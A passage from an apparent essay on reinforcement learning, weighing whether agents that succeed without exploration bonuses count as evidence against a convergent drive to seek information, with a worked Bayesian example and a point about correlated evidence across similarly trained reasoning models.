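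When nothing else could have made an agent explore, its success without a bonus is evidence against the claim that information helps with most tasks. If that claim were true, an agent with a weak prior and no way of learning to explore should usually fail without a bonus. Regular success by such agents would suggest that most tasks require little information. The Atari games where ε-greedy did as well as a bonus are mild evidence for this, although the bonuses may have been poor measures of useful information.

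In the last row, success without a bonus supports the disposition claim, which predicts that an agent will learn to investigate because doing so earns task reward later. Adding a bonus would make the agent's behaviour harder to interpret.

Few real cases fit one row exactly. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that mathematics RLVR belongs in the first row and a 20% chance that it belongs in the second. The chance of success without a bonus is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% if the usefulness claim is true, and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% if it is false. Seeing training succeed without a bonus therefore lowers belief in the claim from 50% to 47.5%.

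Each further success without bonuses would count less against a convergent drive to explore. Most reasoning models learned from similar text through similar training methods, so a strong prior in one probably means a strong prior in the others. Twenty such models are therefore much closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. The same problem arises when counting how many times designers reinvented curiosity.
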